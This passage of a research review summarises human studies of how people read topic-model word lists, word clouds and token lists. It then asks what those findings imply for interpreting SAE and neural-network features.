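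Chang and colleagues suggest that the correlated model could have scored low even if its topics were coherent, because the intruder for one topic may come from a closely related one. Suppose a baseball list contains "inning", "pitcher", "game", "team" and "season", and the intruder is "rebound", from basketball. Many people would miss it but would easily spot "tablespoon". The baseball words are equally coherent in both cases, so the intruder test partly measures how distinct the topics are, which Topic Word Mixing tests more directly.

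A single unrelated word can also give a coherent topic a low score. One topic in the *New York Times* model had the words "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, so the topic scored close to zero, although the other four words share an obvious theme. The workers were right that "taxis" didn't belong, but someone labelling the topic would probably have ignored it and written "politics".

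### Coherence scores without people

Intruder tests cost money and time, so researchers looked for a score that a program could calculate. The usual choice is normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), which is high when a topic's top words often occur near one another in a reference collection of text. For one pair of words,

$$\text{NPMI}(w_i,w_j)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(w_i,w_j)}{P(w_i)\,P(w_j)}}{-\log P(w_i,w_j)}$$

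where $P(w_i,w_j)$ is the chance that both words occur in the same window of text, often ten words long. If each word occurs in one window in 1,000 and the two occur together in one window in 10,000, the pair scores 0.5. Words that occur independently score 0, and words that only ever occur together score 1.

In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) reviewed forty papers that introduced neural topic models. All forty claimed more coherent topics than some earlier model without asking people to judge the topics. Researchers had validated NPMI, an automated coherence score, against human judgments only on older kinds of topic model.

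Hoyle and colleagues tested whether the score still worked by comparing LDA with two neural models, D-VAE and ETM. Each model produced fifty topics from Wikipedia and fifty from the *New York Times*. Some workers took an intruder test, and others rated each topic's top ten words from 1 to 3 for how related they were. Each topic had at least fifteen workers per task, because a statistical calculation showed that the eight used by Chang and colleagues were too few to reliably detect differences between models.

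D-VAE scored clearly highest on NPMI, and LDA was clearly second. The differences were much smaller in the two human tests, where D-VAE came first in the intruder test and LDA in the rating test.

The researchers then estimated how often NPMI would mislead someone choosing between two models. They drew two sets of 50 topics at random from the 150 for a corpus, treated each set as the output of a model, and compared NPMI scores with human judgments of which was better. They repeated this 1,000 times. Depending on the corpus and the human test, 31% to 48% of the significant differences in NPMI did not appear in the human judgments. The best alternative score had a rate of 19% in its most favourable setting. When NPMI showed no significant difference, human judgments did 47% to 78% of the time.

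Individual topics show why the measures disagree. The table gives some of the topics on which NPMI and people differed most.

| Some of the top words | NPMI | Average rating (1–3) | Found the intruder |
|---|---|---|---|
| inc, 6mo, earns, otc, rev, qtr | 0.56 | 1.60 | 77% |
| bedroom, room, bath, taxes, market, broker | 0.30 | 2.00 | 23% |
| condolences, mourns, heartfelt, esteemed | 0.38 | 2.60 | 23% |
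| city, mayor, state, officials, governor | 0.09 | 2.53 | 100% |

Most people could tell which word didn't belong with the financial abbreviations, yet they rated the abbreviations as poorly related. Familiarity probably explains part of this. Workers said they knew the terms over 90% of the time for LDA and ETM but only 70% of the time for D-VAE, and D-VAE's scores rose substantially when Hoyle and colleagues left out people who didn't know the words. Even then, NPMI overstated the differences between models.

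The topics about bedrooms and condolences failed the intruder test for another reason. Both describe real groups of documents, namely property listings and death notices in the *New York Times*. Someone who knows the newspaper could label them correctly, but a worker who sees only the words may not see what "taxes" has to do with "bath". A low coherence score can therefore mean that the reader lacks context, even when the topic fits its documents well.

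### Whether labels fit the documents

Chang and colleagues also tested how well topics match documents, in a task called topic intrusion. A worker reads a document's title and opening sentences, then sees four topics, each shown by its eight most probable words. Three have the largest shares of the document according to the model, and the fourth has a low share. The worker picks the topic that doesn't belong.

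Some wrong answers are worse than others, so the score takes account of how much of the document the model assigned to the chosen topic:

$$\text{TLO}_d^m=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big(\log\hat\theta^m_{d,*}-\log\hat\theta^m_{d,s}\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta^m_{d,*}$ is the share of document $d$ that model $m$ gives to the true intruder, and $\hat\theta^m_{d,s}$ is the share it gives to the topic that person $s$ chose. A correct choice adds 0. If the true intruder's share is 1% and someone picks a topic whose share is 20%, that choice adds about −3. With six correct choices and two such mistakes, the average is about −0.75.

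The correlated topic model generally did worse than the other two here as well. Documents on a narrow subject, such as the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop dance, scored well, while the article "Book" scored badly because it covers history, science and commerce. But participants did not label topics in this task, and people who can match a list to an article may still struggle to say what the topic is about.

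Smith, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Representations for Topic Understanding*, had people write the labels. Their study is also the most direct comparison of displays. They fitted an LDA model with 50 topics to 7,156 *New York Times* articles from January 2007 and showed each topic in four ways, in a box of the same size:

- **Word list:** numbered words in order of probability, all in the same size.
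- **List with bars:** the same list, with a bar for each word's probability.
- **Word cloud:** words placed at random, with larger type for more probable words.
- **Network graph:** circles sized by probability, with lines between words that often occur next to each other in the articles.

Each display had 5, 10 or 20 words, which made twelve versions of every topic. On Mechanical Turk, 589 people wrote 3,212 labels of up to three words. They also described each topic in a sentence and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

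Other people then judged the labels against the ten documents most strongly tied to the topic. They saw each document's title and could open the start of its text. They chose the best and worst of five labels: one from each of the four displays, and one that a program had taken from Wikipedia article titles.

No display produced significantly better labels or sentences than another, though people's labels clearly beat the program's. The test could detect only large differences, so the displays may still not be equally good. With 500 votes for the best label at each number of words, two displays averaging about 110 votes each would have had to differ by roughly 40 votes for the difference to be significant. Smith and colleagues also split votes equally between identical labels, so if the list and the cloud both led someone to write "baseball", a vote for that label couldn't favour either display.

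The program's mistakes show why judges needed to see the documents. It gave the label "death of michael jackson" to a topic whose top words included "death", "family" and "board". The label matches some of the words, but Jackson died in 2009, more than two years after the newspaper printed the articles.

### Time, confidence and copied words

The displays did differ in how long people took. The table gives the average time in seconds to label and describe one topic.

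| Words shown | List | List with bars | Cloud | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 53.0 | 58.4 | 52.7 | 55.0 |
| 10 | 53.2 | 58.7 | 49.4 | 55.6 |
| 20 | 52.1 | 60.7 | 68.4 | 77.9 |

With 20 words, the list was significantly faster than every other display, and the graph was significantly slower. The cloud took 16 seconds longer than the list, with a margin of error of about 12 seconds because individual times varied so much. With 5 or 10 words, the cloud was no slower than the list.

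The time people took to label a topic from the list hardly changed as the list grew from 5 to 20 words. They probably read the first few words and stopped once they had an idea, whereas a cloud has no obvious place to stop. Their labels are consistent with this explanation, since people used higher-ranked words more often and used about as many displayed words whether they had seen 5 or 20.

Confidence hardly varied. All twelve averages were between 3.4 and 3.7, and the graph with five words had the lowest. People felt more confident about topics with higher automatic coherence scores (a correlation of 0.32), but they didn't label those topics significantly faster. Smith and colleagues suggest that people are quick when they understand a topic and also quick to give up when they don't, so a short labelling time isn't clear evidence of understanding.

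In 71% of cases the label contained at least one word from the display. Someone can write "music" for a topic that begins "music, band, songs" without working out anything about the documents. Other labels took more thought. Nearly everyone wrote "tennis" for "open, second, final, won, williams", which required recognizing the US Open and Serena Williams.

Smith and colleagues also found that clouds can hide phrases. The music topic included the words for "jazz singer" and "rock band". The graph joined the words of each phrase with a line, whereas the cloud scattered them. Of the 575 labels that contained a common phrase, 29% came from the graph, 24% from the cloud and 22% from the plain list. These were about 21% of all graph labels, 17% of cloud labels and 16% of list labels. The graph therefore conveyed phrases slightly better, but the cloud did no worse than the list.

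A cloud can also create false phrases by placing unrelated words side by side. Smith and colleagues raise this risk but didn't measure it. Each person labelled one topic at a time, so the study doesn't show whether the results apply to someone browsing a whole model.

### Which tasks suit a word cloud

Readers may want more from a display than a label. In *Taking Word Clouds Apart*, Felix, Franconeri and Bertini (2017) tested four tasks, separately varying how the words were arranged (in rows, in columns or scattered as in a cloud) and how each word's weight was shown (by font size, colour intensity, a bar or a circle). The last two tasks also had a version with no graphic for the weights. All participants came from Mechanical Turk.

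| Task | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how much larger one word's weight is than another's | 60 | Bars and circles were more accurate than font size and colour, and the scattered layout did worst |
| Find a given word among 50 | 60 | Font size and colour were about 1.2 seconds faster than bars and circles |
| Match 24 words to one of four medical specialties in 10 seconds | 150 | No clear difference |
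| Look at words from bad medical reviews for 30 seconds, then name the patients' complaints | 150 | Little difference, and words without any sign of their weight did as well as the rest |

Font size is a poor way to show numbers, but it helps people find large words. This advantage in search time nearly disappeared for words with low weights. Layout mattered less for search, but people found a word at the top left about 1.6 seconds faster than one at the bottom right.

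In the complaints task, people identified problems more often when the words for them were large. Felix and colleagues hadn't planned this analysis, but the result agrees with earlier experiments. In one by Rivadeneira and colleagues, people who saw a cloud for 20 seconds remembered the larger words more often. Eye-tracking studies found that people scan a cloud instead of reading it word by word, and give most of their attention to large words and the top-left corner.

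This is a drawback when the most informative word has a low weight. If "river" is the odd word out among lending terms, a cloud may print it small in the bottom-right corner, where a reader who isn't looking for it may miss it.

Word length seems to be less of a problem than critics feared. Long words take up more space than short ones in the same font size, so they might look more important. According to Felix and colleagues, an experiment by Alexander and colleagues found only a very small effect, which appeared when the font sizes differed by a single pixel. Maurits, Boers and Knevel ask in *Lifting the Fog on Word Clouds* whether clouds mislead people by scaling the wrong property of a word. Doubling a word's font size roughly quadruples its area, so anyone who judges by area will overestimate the difference.

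*An Evaluation of Semantically Grouped Word Cloud Designs*, by Hearst, Pedersen and colleagues, cites a survey of 4,306 users of Wordle, a popular website for making word clouds. About half didn't understand what font size represented.

Felix and colleagues recommend plain lists for getting the gist of a set of words, and bars in columns as a compromise between finding words and reading weights. On this evidence, a cloud is suited to seeing the few heaviest words or quickly checking for a prominent one. People can also get the gist from a cloud, but none of these experiments showed that a cloud works better than a list for this.

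### Grouping words by meaning

The experiments described so far arranged words without regard to meaning, but Hearst and colleagues grouped related words together. Each of their displays contained five clues for each of five categories, such as "menu", "waiter", "dishes", "tablecloth" and "bill" for "restaurant". People had 15 seconds to name the categories and couldn't use any word on the screen, which prevented the copying that was possible in the labelling study.

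One design gave each category its own column, while a Wordle cloud mixed all 25 words. On average, people named 1.37 fewer of the five categories with the mixed clouds. Varying the font size widened this gap because it helped slightly in columns but not in clouds. Of those who gave a preference, 93% preferred the columns for the task and 83% found them better looking.

Eye tracking with ten more people suggests why grouping worked. With columns, their eyes moved to another word in the same category about twice as often as to a word in a different category. With the cloud, they made 0.24 moves within a category for every move between categories. Random movement would give 0.2, since each word has four others in its category and twenty outside it. The cloud therefore gave people almost no help in finding words from the same category.

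The words for a topic or feature with one clear theme don't need grouping. If a feature fires on two unrelated things, two short columns might make both easier to see than a mixed cloud would, but somebody would first have to find the groups. Hearst and colleagues made their groups by hand, from categories that at least 90% of people could guess separately, and didn't test overlapping categories.

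### Clouds that count people instead of words

All these studies took the words and weights as given, but changing what the weights count can matter more than changing the layout. One such change is reranking words by exclusivity. *Word Clouds as Common Voices* (Colonel and Lin, 2025) made another for interviews, where an ordinary cloud fills up with "like" and "um" and one talkative person can make a word look important.

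Their tool uses Llama 3.3, an open language model from Meta, to propose short phrases that sum up the interviews. The model then reads each transcript and marks which of the phrases apply, even if the speaker used different words. The weight of phrase $c$ is the number of transcripts that express it:

$$b(c)=\sum_{t} y(t,c)$$

where $y(t,c)$ is 1 if the model finds the phrase in transcript $t$ and 0 if it doesn't. If one person calls a camera distracting twenty times, the phrase gets a weight of 1. If twenty people each say so once, it gets 20.

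Colonel and Lin compared ordinary topic models with a new tool on 155 transcripts, in which 31 people each discussed five webcam setups for psychiatric assessments. The ordinary models produced lists such as "like, okay, think, would, little". The new tool produced phrases such as "small and compact", "not distracting" and "easy to ignore", which matched the researchers' own notes better.

The tool only partly merged different ways of saying the same thing. Its ten top phrases included "not distracting", "easy to ignore", "less noticeable", "not too visible" and "fades into the background", which arguably express one idea. The comparison also favoured the tool, because the other methods' lists still contained fillers such as "um" and "yeah" that a longer list of stop words would have removed. Colonel and Lin say their observations aren't a controlled user study. The observations show that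 the phrases looked sensible to researchers who knew the interviews, but not that the cloud helps readers reach better conclusions.

The same idea could apply to an input-based list without a language model. For each token, a program could count the documents in which the feature fires on it, instead of adding up the feature's activations. A long document about usury would then count only once for each token.

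### What carries over to neural features

The results on font size, position and bars are the most likely to apply to neural features, because they concern how people see words and numbers on a screen. For example, a reader comparing two logits will probably do better with bars than with font sizes. But token lists also contain word fragments and odd strings, which may be harder to find or remember than the ordinary words in these experiments.

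Results on coherence are a less reliable guide, because a topic's list shows part of the topic itself, while a feature's list leaves out the context in which the feature fires. A list for the "lock" feature could pass an intruder test, because readers would easily spot "banana" among "lock", "unlock" and "mutex", and still mislead them about where the feature fires. A list for the mathematical "the" feature might fail the test even if the feature fires reliably.

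Raters' familiarity with the tokens could also matter more for language model features than for topics. Topic studies mostly used newspapers and encyclopedias, and Chang and colleagues removed names that workers might not know. Language models, however, have features for LaTeX and base64. Crowdworkers who rate the tokens of such a feature as unrelated may not recognize them, like the people who didn't recognize "otc" and "qtr".

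Checking whether a label fits is also harder for a feature than for a topic. Smith and colleagues could compare labels with a topic's documents, but a feature's label must be checked separately against the inputs that activate the feature and the feature's effects on the model's output. Their judges saw only the ten documents most strongly tied to each topic, so the same procedure would leave a feature's weaker activations untested.

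A small difference in speed matters more when there are more items to label. Using a list instead of a cloud saves 16 seconds per item, which comes to 13 minutes for 50 topics. For one layer of Gemma 2 with about 65,000 features, it would save about 290 hours. Few people would label a whole layer by hand, and the calculation assumes that the difference measured on news topics also holds for features, which the topic studies can't show.

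Hoyle and colleagues warn against assuming that a relationship holds beyond the data that established it. Their own case involved moving from old topic models to new ones, a much smaller step than moving from topics to features. Both kinds of model produced topics that people read as lists of words, yet the automatic score was still a poor guide to what people saw.

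## What studies with people found for neural network features

Researchers have tested far fewer people on neural network features than on topics, and most of the tests on features used images. A test of understanding needs a task with a right answer, so that researchers can count how often people succeed. For example, people can predict when a feature will fire on new inputs, predict what the model will output, or look for a fault in the model.

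Many studies ask for opinions instead. In *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026), people saw an image with two lists of five concepts and said which explanation they preferred. Opinions can be too generous. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), 100 people recruited online rated explanations for 60 neurons in image models. Some gave "bird" high marks for precision even though most of the images showed only heads or only wings. If the neuron responds to wings, anyone relying on "bird" would wrongly expect a close-up of a beak to activate it.

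No published study seems to have compared how well people understand the same neural features from word lists, word clouds, activating examples and written descriptions. In the closest comparisons, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had graduate students rate descriptions made from different evidence, and Gu and colleagues tested both images and text descriptions on a prediction task, using GPT-5.6 Terra as the reader instead of people.

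*FaCT* (2025) showed people the ten most activating images for each of 200 concepts in an image model, with or without a visualization of how much each part of the image contributed. No participant saw both versions of the same concept. The study had 38 respondents in ten groups, so only about four people saw each version. A study of token lists and passages could use this design but would need more people.

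### Guessing an image model's choice

In 2021, alongside their word-cloud debugging of text classifiers, Wong and colleagues studied whether a sparse final layer makes an image classifier easier to predict. Workers on Mechanical Turk did the following:

1. Look at five features, chosen at random from those the layer uses to recognise one class of object, along with their weights. The worker doesn't know what the class is.
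2. Look at three photographs and pick the one that best matches the class.

An answer was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class. Across 1,000 tasks, workers chose correctly 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The margin of error was about 3 points for each layer. After a correction for lucky guesses, workers knew the answer in about 45% of tasks with the sparse layer and 3% with the dense one, and the 3% is within the margin of error of zero.

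The results held whether or not the correct photograph actually belonged to the class. This matters because the aim was to predict the model's behavior, including its mistakes.

Workers saw the features as images, so the study isn't evidence that word clouds help people predict a text model's output. It also compared a sparse layer with a dense one, rather than different ways of displaying features. Some of the gap probably arose because, as in the text classifiers, a few features of a dense layer leave out most of what determines its choice, so someone who perfectly understood five of them could still have guessed badly. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten features with the largest weights in one of their ImageNet classifiers, accuracy fell from 61.2% to 29.0% with the dense layer, but only from 60.0% to 45.8% with the sparse layer.

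### Predicting when a feature fires

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020) also asked people to predict activations, by choosing which of two images strongly activates a given part of an image model. People chose correctly more often when guided by real photographs than by feature visualizations, which are synthetic images made to activate that part as strongly as possible.

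Barron and Whitehead's word clouds are the text counterpart of those synthetic images, since each shows an artificial input that would activate a unit most strongly. The image result suggests that real passages might work better than such clouds. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a word cloud is much easier to read than many synthetic images.

For language models, the closest thing to a prediction test is an intruder test that uses passages instead of words. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, wanted to measure how understandable SAE features are without first writing descriptions of them. They trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a very small language model, and built each test as follows:

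1. Divide the feature's activations into ten equal groups, or deciles, from weakest to strongest, and pick a decile at random.
2. Draw four passages of 32 tokens from that decile and highlight the tokens that activate the feature.
3. Add an intruder, a passage that activates other features but not this one, and highlight about the same number of its tokens at random.
4. Ask the judge which of the five passages doesn't belong.

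People's accuracy on 56 features averaged 65% overall and 78% for the strongest activations, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven. It was up to 20 points lower for weak activations than for strong ones, but still well above chance. For the easiest features, it stayed above 75% even in the lowest activation deciles.

The human judges were Paulo and Belrose themselves. They didn't know which decile the passages came from, but people who build SAEs may well notice patterns that others would miss. The scores for single features are also rough, because most come from only 10 to 20 tests. If the true accuracy for a feature is 65%, a score from 15 tests could easily be more than 10 points off.

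Language models took the same tests. The table shows how closely each model's accuracy across the 56 features correlated with the human results.

| Judge | Correlation with human accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.84 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |

The better models were therefore good substitutes for human judges when ranking features, although Claude was less accurate than the judges on most features. Two common scores for written descriptions agreed less well with human accuracy, at 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.50 for detection. Some of that difference is expected, because the people and the models both did the intruder test, while fuzzing and detection are different tasks.

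Two people also judged a smaller set of 40 features, and their scores correlated at 0.87. Each feature had only three to five tests, so chance alone should have made the correlation lower. The two people may have seen the same passages, in which case the correlation shows that they agreed about those passages but is weaker evidence about the features.

The highlighting makes it possible to pass the test without understanding the feature. For the feature that fires on "the" in mathematical prose, four passages would have "the" highlighted, and the intruder would probably have another word highlighted, such as "seven". Anyone could pick the intruder without noticing the mathematics. A high score shows that people saw some difference between the intruder and the other passages, but a top-token list might have revealed the same difference.

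Paulo and Belrose also ran a version in which all five passages activate the feature and the intruder differs only in strength. If a feature had one meaning and was either on or off, nobody should find this intruder more often than chance, which is 20%. When the intruder came from the weakest decile and the other four passages came from the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51% of the time. When the passages were mostly weak and the intruder was strong, the model succeeded only about 13% of the time. This may be because the strong passage is the clearest example of the pattern, so the model picks a weak passage as the intruder instead. Nobody tested this version on people, but the results are another sign that a feature's strongest examples can differ from its weakest ones.

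*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which people had to predict activations directly. The survey covered two SAE features from an image model, and the results include 16 people. They first described what each feature responds to, then rated how strongly it would respond to new images on a scale from 0 to 2. The score was the correlation between predicted and real activations, as in Bills and colleagues' work on neurons.

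| Feature | People's average score | Gemma's score |
|---|---|---|
| "Branches" | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| "Water" | 0.63 | 0.88 |

Most people identified the concepts correctly, and so did Gemma, Google's open language model, which worked from captions instead of the images. Predicting the activations was harder. People's scores for "water" varied widely (standard deviation 0.31). Six of the 20 test images didn't activate the feature, and only seven people recognised this for all or nearly all of the six. Those seven had written more detailed descriptions than the others.

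A person can find the right word for a feature and still not know where it fires. The label "water" doesn't specify whether a wet rock or a distant lake counts, so people had to decide for themselves. Two features and 16 people are too few to show how large this problem is, but the result is a good reason not to treat a correct label as proof that someone understands the feature.

### Why "problems" predicts a good review

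People can also misread a word list that describes a model perfectly. *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2024) examines classifiers of Amazon product reviews. These were logistic regression models, not neural networks, and each word had its own weight, so a list of the words with the highest weights fully shows how the model treats them. Even so, "problems" counted as evidence for a positive review and "fit" as evidence for a negative one.

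"Problems" can be a positive sign because happy customers write "no more problems" or "without any problems", and "fit" can be a negative sign because people mostly mention fit when a product doesn't fit. The same word can also have opposite effects in different classifiers. "Minutes" was a positive sign for car products, which people could install in minutes, but a negative sign for pet products, which broke within minutes.

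Qu and colleagues recruited 300 people online through Prolific and gave each of them four puzzling words. People judged whether each word was a sign of a positive or negative review, described situations in which a reviewer would use it that way, and decided whether the model should treat it as strong evidence. The right answer to the last question was always yes, because removing any of these words made the classifier significantly worse.

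There were six versions of the interface, with 50 people using each. One had no help, and the others used one or two of these tools:

- **Distribution:** a pie chart of how many reviews containing the word were positive and how many were negative.
- **Examples:** 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word.
- **Phrases:** up to five short phrases for each sentiment, such as "installs in minutes", with a few reviews for each phrase.

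Without help, people judged the sentiment correctly 50% of the time. In 25% of cases, they judged it correctly and also accepted the word as strong evidence. Guessing would give the same figures. The table shows which tools produced a statistically significant improvement.

| Tools | Judged sentiment correctly | Also accepted the word as evidence | Described valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
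| Examples | No | Yes | Yes |
| Phrases | Yes | No | Yes |
| Examples and distribution | Yes | Yes | No |
| Phrases and distribution | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of these, the pie chart is the most like a top-token list with scores, because it gives the reader a word and a number. It helped people give the model's answer but did not help them explain it. Qu and colleagues warn that people may accept a model's behaviour on the basis of numbers alone, without understanding the reasons for it.

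Examples alone probably failed on the first question because people saw equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, which hid the imbalance they needed to notice. Showing examples in their real proportions might have worked better. The 50% figure without help can't be used to estimate how often word lists confuse people in general, because Qu and colleagues deliberately chose confusing words.

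People's opinions of the tools didn't match their performance. People who had only the pie chart made significantly more correct judgments than people without help, but they didn't rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy. Both combinations improved these ratings. None of the tools made people more confident in their answers.

The phrases came from a simple search that could also work for neural features. The program starts with the word, adds up to five neighbouring words on each side, and stops at the shortest phrase that another language model rates as clearly positive or negative. It then selects phrases that are common and differ from one another. For an SAE feature, the program could stop at the shortest phrase that activates the feature. An input-based list would then show "don't stop" instead of "stop", though each entry would be a few words longer.

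### What users of feature tools did and said

Researchers who build tools for exploring models often test the tools with small groups of users. *ConceptViz* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool for SAE features, as did Kerrigan and colleagues with SAEfarer. *InfoCIR* (Dravilas, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested an image search tool that includes a word cloud.

| Tool | Who took part | Measured performance | Stated opinions |
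|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptViz | 12 computer science students with experience of language-model research | None reported | Average ratings between 4.33 and 4.67 out of 5 |
| SAEfarer | 5 PhD students in interpretability or explainability | None reported | Average usability score of 79 out of 100 |
| InfoCIR | 8 master's students in AI | Successful searches rose from 3 of 8 to 7 of 8, and average time fell from 277 to 133 seconds | 5 of 8 found the panel that suggests new search prompts most helpful |

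ConceptViz gives each feature a page showing its vocabulary projection, the tokens that activate it most and some passages. Users rated this page 4.42 out of 5 for helping them understand what features mean, and one said that seeing both kinds of token information helped them do so quickly. But the tool's other five views scored between 4.42 and 4.58, so the ratings don't show whether the token lists helped more than anything else. Li and colleagues also asked all the users to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions". They report ratings and comments, but not how many people found a suitable feature.

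In one trial run with experts, the tokens listed for a feature were "plant", "plants" and "planted", and its automated description was about plants. A chart comparing each passage's activation with its similarity to the description showed an exception, a passage that strongly activated the feature but in which "plant" meant a factory. The token list was correct, but the user needed the passage to discover that the feature responds to more than one sense of the word.

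InfoCIR is the only one of the three tools with measured results, but its word cloud doesn't describe a learned feature. Users search with a picture and a written prompt, and the cloud shows the labels of the images returned. Students had five minutes to find a cartoon-like porcupine or Boston terrier, once with a basic version of the tool and once with the full version.

Four students failed with the basic version and succeeded with the full one, and nobody did the reverse. If the versions were equally good, four changes would all go in the same direction by chance one time in eight. Dravilas and colleagues swapped the order of the two animals between groups, but everyone used the basic version first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

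Even if the whole improvement is real, it can't be credited to the word cloud, which was one of several additions. The cloud shared a panel with a bar chart of the same labels. One student said this panel led them to replace "small black and white dog" with "Boston Terrier", which improved the search. Others said it helped them orient themselves more than it helped them improve a prompt quickly. That is a sensible use for a cloud with a few prominent words, but the evidence for it is the stated opinion of eight people.

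SAEfarer's five users spent 30 minutes exploring a classifier of news articles through text snippets, and they commonly asked to see the whole article around a snippet. When a feature seemed to be associated with the classifier's mistakes, they couldn't tell from a few words whether the classifier was wrong or the article was mislabeled. Some also had trouble reproducing what they saw, because a snippet copied into the tool's test box could produce different activations without the surrounding words.
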